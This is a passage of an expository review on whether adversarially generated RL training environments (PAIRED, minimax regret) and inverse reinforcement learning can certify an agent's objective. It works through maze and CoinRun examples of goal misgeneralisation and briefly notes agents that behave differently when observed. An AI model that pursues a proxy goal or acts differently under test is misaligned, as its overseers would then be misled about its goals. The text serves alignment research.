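# What Adversarially Generated Training Environments Can and Cannot Certify About an Agent's Objective

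## Generated training environments and what it would mean to certify an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent trained in a single environment tends to learn little that is useful in others, so developers train agents in many. Because writing all these environments by hand is impractical, a second program, the generator, usually makes them. Some generators draw environments at random, while others search for ones the current agent handles badly.

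An agent that still scores well after such a search has passed a harder test than one that met only random environments. Its score may be evidence of what it is pursuing as well as how skilled it is. How far the score can certify the agent's objective depends on what "certify" means, since the word covers several quite different claims.

### A mouse in a maze

One toy example can explain most of the vocabulary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated mouse in a maze on a 13 by 13 grid. The mouse can step up, down, left or right. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after 128 moves with no reward. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner.

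A *level* is one choice of walls, starting square for the mouse, and square for the cheese. The *level space*, written Θ, is the set of all levels that a generator could in principle produce. Even for this maze, there are 169 × 168 ways to place the mouse and the cheese and 2¹⁶⁷ wall patterns for the remaining squares, giving about 5 × 10⁵⁴ levels. A training run of 200 million moves, the length used for this maze, includes only a tiny fraction of them.

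A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each available move a probability in every situation. The policy's *return* on a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every move before the one that earns it. A factor near 1 makes an agent far-sighted, and a factor near 0 makes it favor immediate reward (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). The maze experiments use 0.999, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on move *d* earns 0.999 to the power *d* − 1.

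"Go to the cheese" is the *intended goal*, the reward function the designer wants the mouse to pursue. "Go to the top-left corner" is a different reward function, but when the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to both is the same. Training on such levels therefore rewards the mouse equally for pursuing either one. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal* because it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels. A *distinguishing level* is one where pursuing the proxy goal scores badly under the intended goal. Levels with reachable cheese outside the corner are usually distinguishing levels.

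*Regret* puts a number on "badly". It is the best return that any policy could achieve on a level minus the return that the agent gets there:

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of return(π′, θ) − return(π, θ)

In a maze with the cheese in the corner, 20 moves from the mouse, the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.981. A mouse that takes the shortest route to the corner earns that return, so its regret is zero. If the cheese is instead 12 moves away and off the route to the corner, the best possible return is 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989. The corner-seeking mouse still goes to the corner and stays there until time runs out, so it earns nothing and its regret is about 0.989.

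By comparison, a mouse that seeks the cheese but wastes 20 moves in the first maze earns about 0.962, a regret of roughly 0.02. On a distinguishing level, the wrong goal therefore produces about fifty times as much regret as slowness. Averaging over training levels can hide this difference. If one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse loses about 0.001 of return on average, a twentieth of what the slow mouse loses by wasting moves in every maze.

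### When skill carries over and the goal does not

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there, as the corner-seeking mouse does when someone moves the cheese. In an ordinary failure to generalise, the agent loses its capability and, for example, bumps into walls. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The mouse example is adapted from one of their mazes, though their cheese was in the upper right.

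Their best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent ran and jumped as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Success rates alone can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that even this small gap may exist only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

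More varied training helps, and sometimes a small change is enough to make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. The maze required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a patch around its usual corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the patch was quite large. How much variety is enough therefore depends on the task, and nobody has a formula for calculating it in advance.

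A harder problem is that an agent may not have a single objective to find. Ideally, the *agent's objective* would mean whatever its behaviour is directed at across all situations, including untested ones. The CoinRun agent fits this definition awkwardly because its training method uses two components, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes the actor better than "be at the wall", which describes the critic.

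*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), by contrast, gives some support for describing agents as having objectives, at least in small mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. Training did not determine what an agent should do with most of these pairs, but the agents' choices were still quite regular. A single score per object, fitted to part of the data, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

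In the same experiments, agents trained on one goal and then another kept a preference for features of the first goal, even where the second lacked them. Two agents whose training ends on the same task can therefore still prefer different things outside it, and their scores on that task would not show the difference.

### Three ways to choose levels

If distinguishing levels are what separates one goal from another, it matters a great deal which levels the generator picks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) named this problem *unsupervised environment design*, or UED. In UED, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls and cheese, and a generator sets them automatically in response to the agent's current policy. Papers in the field also call the generator the teacher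 or the adversary, and the agent the student. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the two are coupled, because the agent learns from its experience on the current levels and the generator uses information from the agent's behaviour to produce the next ones.

The simplest option, *domain randomisation*, draws levels from a fixed distribution regardless of the agent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the special case of UED in which the teacher assigns every level the same value. If the distribution nearly always puts the cheese in the corner, the mouse keeps getting levels where going to the corner works.

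A generator can instead look for levels where the agent's return is lowest. At first this might catch a corner-seeking mouse, since moving the cheese drives the mouse's return to zero. Walling the cheese in also drives the return to zero, so the two kinds of level score the same until the mouse improves. Once it learns to fetch cheese from odd places, its return there rises to nearly 1, while its return in a maze with unreachable cheese stays at zero whatever it learns. The search therefore drifts towards the impossible mazes, and nothing in the score moves it back.

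In practice, minimising an agent's return can fill its training with unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built return-minimising generators that keep a store of the lowest-scoring levels. The cheese is unreachable in about 18% of randomly sampled corner-cheese mazes, but the share in the generators' stores was around 80% for most training mixtures. The agents did not learn to perform well in any mazes, including ordinary ones, probably because they so rarely met a reward to learn from. Dennis and colleagues saw the same collapse in a simulated hopping robot, whose reward fell to zero and stayed there once the adversary could push on its joints at full strength.

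Choosing levels to maximise regret stops the generator from favouring impossible mazes. If the cheese is unreachable, the best possible return and the mouse's return are both zero, so regret is zero too. A level has high regret only when some policy could do well there and the present one does not. For a corner-seeking mouse, that means reachable cheese away from the corner, and the generator can find such levels without anyone specifying that corners are the issue. Regret is also slightly higher on easier levels. Cheese two moves away and off the mouse's route gives a regret of 0.999, against 0.989 for cheese twelve moves away. Dennis and colleagues make the general point that, where speed earns a bonus, regret is greatest on the easiest task the agent still fails, which gives the agent something within reach to learn next.

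Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which nobody knows in a complicated environment. Practical generators therefore rank levels by a *score function*, a computable stand-in for regret. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, bases its score on the return of a second agent.

Dennis and colleagues match these options to three rules from decision theory for making decisions under ignorance, that is, without probabilities for the possible states of the world.

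- Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all states as equally likely and picks the option with the best average, which corresponds to sampling levels uniformly.
- Wald's maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which corresponds to training against a return-minimising generator.
- Savage's *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which corresponds to training against a regret-maximising generator.

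The mouse's case matches Laplace only loosely. A uniform draw from Θ would put the cheese in the corner in about one level in 169, so training would hardly reinforce the proxy goal. The problem comes from a skewed distribution, which a designer cannot simply correct without knowing which feature is skewed.

Two small examples from Dennis and colleagues show the weaknesses of maximin and averaging. In the first, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the policy that always scores 0 because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret selects the other policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always scores 0. In the second example, one policy scores 75, which counts as success, in each of five environments. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining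 one. Averaging selects one of those five, since they average 80, even though each fails in one environment. Minimax regret selects the policy that always scores 75, because its largest regret is 25 and theirs is 100. The corner-seeking mouse resembles the policies that average 80, because it does very well on nearly all levels and fails on a few that barely affect its average.

### What "certified" could mean

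A *certificate* is a statement about the agent that follows from training or test results together with stated assumptions. People use the word for at least three such statements, and the mouse example makes their differences easiest to see.

A **regret certificate** is a guarantee that the agent's regret is below some bound ε on every level in a stated space Θ. Such a guarantee can be strong. In the 13 by 13 maze, no reachable cheese is more than 128 moves away, so the best return on any solvable level is at least 0.88. A mouse with regret of at most 0.05 on every solvable level must therefore reach the cheese in at least 94% of attempts on each one, wherever the cheese is. The view that regret-seeking generators rule out wrong goals is a claim about such certificates, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of it for idealised training. They explicitly assume that training can include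 distinguishing levels once the generator has found them, and that the reward signal on those levels is reliable.

Even a perfect regret certificate would not show that the mouse's objective is to reach the cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, and in this maze nothing else ends it early. A mouse whose objective is to end the episode as fast as possible would take the same shortest routes on every solvable level, so its regret would be zero throughout Θ. No generator restricted to Θ could expose it, because Θ contains no level on which the two goals require different behavior.

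A **reward certificate** addresses that gap by identifying the reward function the agent is pursuing, up to a stated ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, remains because some changes to the reward function, such as doubling the value of cheese, don't change behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Whether the agent values the cheese or ending the episode is an experimental ambiguity, and a maze with a separate exit would settle it. The view that well-chosen environments can reveal an agent's reward function is about this kind of certificate. Unlike a regret certificate, a reward certificate assumes that the agent's behaviour fits some reward function reasonably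 well. The CoinRun agent that walked through the wall it favoured is a reason to check that assumption before relying on it.

Most people want a **conduct certificate**, a guarantee that the agent will pursue the intended goal in use. If regret is below ε on every level in Θ, then average regret is below ε on any mixture of those levels, however different from the training mixture. But this bound extends to use only if the situations there lie in Θ, or resemble it closely enough, and the agent behaves there as it did under test. A reward certificate also requires the agent to behave the same way in use as under test, since an agent that acts differently when observed would lead the observer to infer the wrong reward function. People who hold that passing tests only bounds failures where the tests took place are objecting to the conduct certificate. They can accept the mathematics behind the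 other two certificates, because they object to the step from the tested levels to everything else.

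## The case that regret-seeking generators rule out wrong goals

A regret-seeking generator is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which wrong goal an agent will learn, which usually nobody does. If a wrong goal matters, pursuing it must produce regret on some level, and a generator that maximises regret will seek out that level whatever the goal is. The agent then trains there until pursuing the wrong goal is no longer rewarded, and the generator moves on to the next weakness. Once no level with substantial regret remains, no wrong goal that substantially reduces the agent's return can remain either.

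Dennis and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2020, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a theorem about goals in 2025. The later paper also argues that the approach should improve with time, because more capable AI systems should make more capable generators, which will be better at finding or building the rare levels that reveal a wrong goal.

### How PAIRED works

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains three neural networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent the developer wants to use. The *antagonist* is a second agent with the same abilities, whose performance shows what was achievable. The *generator* builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps.

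1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it works on a 13 by 13 grid and places the agent's start, then the goal square, then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt that level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three update their policies.

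The protagonist can't influence the antagonist's return, so on any given level, the same behaviour minimises regret and maximises the protagonist's own return. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both agents the ordinary maze reward and using regret only to train the generator. Agents trained that way learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because chance variation in the antagonist's return makes regret a noisy signal.

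In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal on move *M* out of a possible *T* earns 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*, and an agent that never reaches it earns nothing. If *T* is 250 and we ignore discounting, the generator's reward is as follows.

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 20 moves away, only the antagonist reaches it | 0.928 | 0 | 0.928 |
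| Goal 50 moves away, only the antagonist reaches it | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Goal 20 moves away, both reach it | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator gets no reward for an unsolvable level because the antagonist fails there too. Once the protagonist has mastered the short mazes, the generator gets reward only for longer ones.

Because unsolvable levels have zero regret, training can also stall at the start. Dennis and colleagues tried another generator that filled in the grid one square at a time. Agents trained with it solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version described above. Their explanation is that an untrained generator of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Neither agent can learn anything in them, so regret stays at zero and the generator has no signal about what to build instead.

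### What the theory of PAIRED promises

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret favours success whenever "success" is clear-cut. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Every achievable return counts as either a success or a failure, and every success scores higher than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group.
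- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. The policy in the last condition has regret below the gap, *C*, on every level, because its regret is at most the spread among successes on a solvable level and the spread among failures on an unsolvable one. A minimax regret policy's largest regret is no greater, so its regret is also below *C* on every level. Failing on a solvable level means regret of at least *C*, so a minimax regret policy never fails on one.

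The mouse and cheese example easily meets the conditions. Successes score between 0.88 and 1 and failures score 0, so the gap of 0.88 is much wider than the spread of 0.12. The reward in PAIRED's own mazes does not meet them. An agent that arrives on the last permitted move scores only 0.1, so successes spread over 0.9 and the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. Failing in a maze whose quickest route takes 50 moves gives a regret of 0.82, while taking 245 moves to reach a goal ten moves away gives a regret of 0.846, so minimax regret would treat the late success as worse than the failure. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how the designer scores late arrivals.

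A separate theorem shows that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The training game must be at a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and the antagonist and generator must also be unable to gain by changing theirs together. The proof treats those two as one player, which makes the game a two-player contest where one side gains exactly what the other loses, and then applies the standard minimax theorem for such games. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, but the theorem describes the algorithm's intended outcome.

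The condition that the generator and antagonist change together matters a great deal for goals. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist have both learned to go to the corner, and the generator always puts the cheese there. Neither agent can score higher on these levels. If the generator alone moves the cheese, both agents miss it and regret stays at zero. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which both agents pursue the wrong goal. The players can leave it only if the generator moves the cheese and, at the same time, the antagonist learns to fetch it.

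One conference reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues asked how often such coordination happens in practice. Another saw little reason to expect the antagonist to be the better agent, and if it isn't, the regret estimates would be wrong. The experiments give some support to the first concern. Dennis and colleagues tested two variants with no fixed antagonist, in which whichever agent is currently performing best sets the standard, and both did worse than the original.

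### What PAIRED agents could do

The 2020 experiments tested skill. Agents trained on generated mazes, seeing only a 5 by 5 patch at a time, and then attempted new mazes with no further training. Every method did well on the easiest test levels. On a hand-designed level called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising generator and 0% for agents trained by domain randomisation. On another hand-designed level, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents, so 18% is nine successes.

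Samvelyan later rebuilt PAIRED in MiniHack, a toolkit for making small dungeon-exploration tasks. The protagonist got better there too at rooms harder than any it had trained in.

These success rates are now of historical interest. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports solve rates above 90% on Labyrinth and on a difficult level called StandardMaze3. The study did not re-run PAIRED, so the numbers are not a direct comparison. Its method scores a level by how much one training step on it changes the agent's parameters, not by regret. High transfer scores evidently don't require a regret-seeking generator, so the case for regret has to rest on something other than the agent's skill.

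None of these experiments included a rival goal. An agent that reaches the goal square in a new maze has shown that it can navigate, but no other object reliably appeared with the square in training, so the agent had no obvious proxy to follow.

### Levels that can tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return under the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is any maze with the cheese walled in, because no policy can reach the cheese and every policy is therefore optimal for the intended goal.

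The words "at least one" matter because two mice can pursue the proxy goal equally well and have very different regret. The proxy goal rewards the mouse only once, on its first visit to the corner, so a mouse that then fetches the cheese pursues that goal just as perfectly as one that stays put. Suppose the corner is 10 moves from the mouse, the cheese is 12 moves away, and the two are 16 moves apart. The mouse that stays in the corner has a regret of 0.989. The mouse that goes on to the cheese reaches it on move 26 and has a regret of only 0.014. This level therefore creates strong pressure in training to change only the mouse that stays.

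Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely trains on the kind of level it will mostly face in deployment.

### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is about ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Since real training stops short of perfection, a policy counts as acceptable if its average return is within a tolerance ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than β × *C* short of the best return there under the intended goal.

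The proof constructs such a policy. On each *C*-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal course that loses more than *C*, and on all other levels it follows any proxy-optimal course. In training, the policy by definition loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, since returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average training loss is therefore at most α, which is within tolerance. In deployment, a share β of the levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than *C* on each, so the average shortfall is at least β*C*.

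The theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but not that training will produce one, because it assumes nothing about which of the acceptable policies a learning algorithm tends to find. Brown and Young study that question empirically by trying to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained.

### Why a small worst-case regret cannot

Theorem 2 replaces the fixed mixture with a generator that picks, for each policy, the mixture of levels on which that policy's regret is largest. It accepts any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy could achieve. In deployment, every accepted policy's return is within ε of the best.

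The proof is short. The deployment mixture is one of the mixtures the generator could have picked, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its largest regret. The agent can also see which level it is on, so one policy could in principle play optimally on all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Putting these together:

regret in deployment ≤ largest regret over Θ ≤ 0 + ε

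Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, that the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on each of those and 0 on the others, and that the tolerance is 0.02. The mouse's average regret is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it passes the test of average return. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, its average regret in deployment is 0.9. A regret-maximising generator produces only distinguishing levels, where the mouse's regret is 1, fifty times the tolerance, so the mouse fails. A mouse that always fetches the cheese but is slow enough to have a regret of 0.019 in every maze passes both tests.

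A developer could also exclude the corner-seeker by demanding a better average, with a tolerance below 0.01. But that tolerance has to shrink with the share of distinguishing levels. If only one level in 100,000 were distinguishing, it would have to be below 0.00001, while the regret tolerance could stay at 0.02. The most important advantage of the approach is that the developer doesn't need to know α, β, *C* or the proxy goal, because the regret bound contains none of them.

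Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse result, that any policy staying within ε of the best return on every possible mixture of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy. Other training methods might happen to find such a policy, but a developer who wants robustness to every shift within Θ needs an approximate minimax regret policy regardless of how it is trained.

They also show that a return-minimising generator gives no comparable guarantee, because a single maze with walled-in cheese makes the worst-case return zero for every policy, including the corner-seeking one.

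Theorem 2 nearly restates its premise, but it provides a clear target for training. An agent that meets the target cannot have a wrong goal that leads to high regret, and the designer does not have to list such goals in advance. The theorem does not show that any real algorithm reaches this target. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods often, though not always, pursued the intended goal where agents trained with domain randomisation did not.

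### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies only if Θ contains the levels the agent will face in deployment and the developer can train on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators and learned models that generate environments to cover a very wide space of levels. They accept that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, another approach is necessary, such as having the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

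It also needs the reward to be correct on rare levels, and a regret-seeking generator could make errors there worse. Suppose a bug in 1% of mazes rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. Under domain randomisation, those mazes have a weight of 1%. A mouse that goes to the cheese, as the designer intended, will have high regret on them, so a regret-seeking generator will keep picking them until the mouse learns to go to the corner there. Designers tend to check their reward functions on ordinary cases, so the levels the generator picks most often may be those where the reward is least reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such edge cases and leave the problem to future work.

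The remaining two assumptions are that the generator is optimal and that the agent observes the level. The paper relaxes both and gives a weaker bound for each.

For an imperfect generator, let δ be the extra regret that a perfect generator could have extracted from the trained policy. If the policy is within ε of the best response to the levels it was given, its shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ. For example, if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.03, the shortfall is at most 0.05. A second version of the result assumes that the generator comes within η of the maximum regret against every possible policy, and gives a bound of ε + η.

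This bound is reassuring if the generator is slightly imperfect, but useless if it misses a whole class of levels. For example, a generator that builds only corner mazes finds zero regret for the corner-seeking mouse when it could have found 0.989. δ is then 0.989 and the bound is about 1.01, which is more than any policy can lose.

If an agent cannot see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable. For example, two levels might differ only in which of two one-way doors leads to the cheese, and the mouse must choose a door with no clue about which is right. Regret compares the mouse with a policy that picks the right door on each level. If the right door earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the best the mouse can do is choose at random, for a regret of 0.5 on both levels.

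The bound for such agents is ε + *g*, where *g* is the unavoidable regret on the worst mixture of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the cheese is always in plain view in deployment, no regret there is unavoidable, so *g* is 0.5 and the bound with a tolerance of 0.02 is 0.52. A mouse that ignores visible cheese half the time still counts as a minimax regret policy, because its worst-case regret is no larger than the regret that the two doors make unavoidable for any mouse. This weaker bound applies to agents like those in the PAIRED mazes, which saw only a small patch at a time.

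Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that, in this situation, once the agent reaches the unavoidable bound everywhere, the generator picks only levels where regret can fall no further. They propose solving the game repeatedly, each time for levels that no earlier generator has sampled, while preserving what the agent has already achieved. They prove that each repetition keeps the original minimax regret guarantee and never worsens the largest regret on the levels not yet sampled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like this could address the gap *g*.

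### A limit on lost return, within the level space

Theorem 2 limits how much return the agent can lose, but it does not identify the agent's goal, so a wrong goal that loses little return can survive. One example is the mouse that visits the corner before fetching the cheese. If the corner is 60 moves away and the cheese is right beside the mouse, the detour reduces the return by about 0.11, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes this mouse. The tolerance excludes it only because the reward penalises lateness. With almost no penalty and plenty of time, the detour would reduce the return by almost nothing on any level, and the mouse would pass even though it went to the corner first every time.

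Whether a small loss is acceptable depends on what the reward measures. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that judging agents by their distance from the best possible result does not separate merely suboptimal agents from harmful ones. They name the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues as an example of this practice. They propose comparing an agent with a *baseline value*, the value attained if nobody deploys the agent.

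Suppose the best possible return is 1 and the agent's regret is 0.02, so it achieves 0.98. That is a great improvement over a baseline of 0.5, but if the baseline is 0.99, people would be better off without the agent. This problem doesn't arise in the maze, where the baseline is 0 because no cheese gets fetched without a mouse. The baseline could be high for an agent working in a setting that people have already arranged to their liking, and a developer would need to know it before deciding how much regret to accept.

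An agent can fall short of the baseline without causing a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase, for example, does little harm. To measure how bad the harm is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. It is typically far below the baseline. The closer an agent's performance falls to it, the more of the existing benefits the agent has undone. A regret bound can rule out catastrophe in this sense only if the tolerance is small compared with the distance between the baseline and orthogonal value.

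The theorem provides no bound for levels outside Θ. A mouse with zero regret on every 13 by 13 maze could ignore the cheese in every larger maze without contradicting Theorem 2. Agents sometimes remain skilled well beyond their training levels. Yuan and colleagues' agents, for example, trained on 15 by 15 mazes and solved 72.3% of 51 by 51 mazes. But that is an experimental finding about skill, and the regret proof does not imply it.

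## The case that well-chosen environments reveal an agent's reward function

A regret bound does not identify an agent's goal, but an observer can work backwards to the goal from the agent's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to supply reward functions for artificial agents. An observer can apply the same methods to a trained agent whose goal is in doubt.

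### Why one environment is never enough

Suppose the observer knows the environment and sees what the agent would do in every state. If the agent is optimal, each action it takes must lead to at least as much discounted reward as any alternative. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the reward functions that fit the behaviour form a region with flat sides. The true reward function is somewhere in that region, but the observer can't tell from the behaviour which one it is.

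Some of the other reward functions are the true one in different units. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change its choices in any environment. They therefore rescale every reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The added amount has to go to every state, including the one that represents the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent's choices can change. For example, if a mouse earns a bonus on every move until it eats the cheese, and nothing afterwards, it might earn more by not eating.

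A constant reward function, which values all states equally, also fits any behaviour, because an agent with nothing to gain may do anything. No number of environments can exclude it. Amin and Singh require an algorithm to be right only about agents that prefer some states to others. Both the choice of units and the constant reward count as representational ambiguity.

More environments can remove the remaining, experimental ambiguity. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent on a small grid takes the shortest path to square *x* from wherever it starts. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* has a smaller reward. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent heads for *y* when *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is only 4, then *y* must be rewarding. The distances also give a lower bound on its reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷,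 or about a fifth, of what *x* is worth.

### Measuring rewards with gambles

The number of environments needed depends on what the experimenter can change. Amin and Singh begin with an experimenter who can set any rule for how actions move the agent between a fixed set of states. Their algorithm for this case has two stages.

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The experimenter pairs up the states. In each one, the agent can stay or jump to the partner state, and an agent that stays values its state at least as highly as the partner. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each environment halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
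2. **Measure the other states against those two.** In each remaining state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability *p* and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble is worth *p* on the rescaled reward, so an agent that takes it values its current state at *p* or less. The experimenter then adjusts *p* and asks again, halving the possible range each time. Every state has its own *p*, so these searches also run in parallel.

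With eight states, the first stage takes at most three environments to find the best state and three to find the worst. Suppose one of the other six states has a true value of 0.3. The agent takes the gamble at *p* = 0.5, declines it at 0.25 and takes it at 0.375. After seven such choices, the state's value must lie between about 0.297 and 0.305. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices reduce its width from 1 to 1/128, or about 0.008, which is within a precision of 0.01. The total is at most 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 environments. For 1,000 states it is at most 27, because doubling the number of states adds only two environments.

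### When the experimenter can only build walls

Amin and Singh consider that degree of control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm tracks the region of reward functions that still fit the agent's observed behaviour. For each available environment, it calculates the least of this region that the agent's behaviour there could eliminate, and it picks the environment where that minimum is largest.

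This greedy method has a performance guarantee because observations have diminishing returns, meaning a given observation never eliminates more of the region later than it would have earlier. If the best possible strategy eliminates a certain volume with *n* environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume with at most *n* × ln(*V*/ε) environments, where *V* is the starting volume. With *V* = 1 and ε = 0.01, ln(*V*/ε) is about 4.6, so the greedy method needs at most 47 environments to come within 0.01 of the volume the best strategy eliminates with 10.

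The guarantee covers only what the available environments can show, so it would not help expose the mouse that wants the episode to end unless some maze had a separate exit. Volume can also be a misleading measure when there are many states. If there are 100 states, narrowing the reward of one state to 1% of its range eliminates 99% of the volume but leaves the rewards of the other 99 states as uncertain as before.

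The method still did well in simulation. Amin and Singh used a 10 by 10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, and they let the experimenter change the grid only by adding or removing walls. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's value, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Method | Mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
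| Best method using random mazes | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

An observer who found the big reward and missed all five small ones would have an error of 1. Random mazes did little better, and their results seemed to have stopped improving. The greedy method was accurate enough to distinguish squares worth 1 from squares worth nothing.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extended the approach to cases where the experimenter cannot change the environment and can only set additional rewards for each task.

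### When two environments are enough

The gambles are necessary because an agent that always takes the best action reveals which option it prefers but not by how much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose partly at random, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's long-run value and λ sets how random the agent is. The choice frequencies of such an agent reveal how strong its preferences are. If λ is 1 and the agent goes left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time, *Q* must be about 1 higher for left than for right.

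Even with exact frequencies for every state, one environment is not enough, because *Q* combines the immediate reward with everything that follows. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can assign any long-run values *v* to the states and still find exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy π:

reward(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state)

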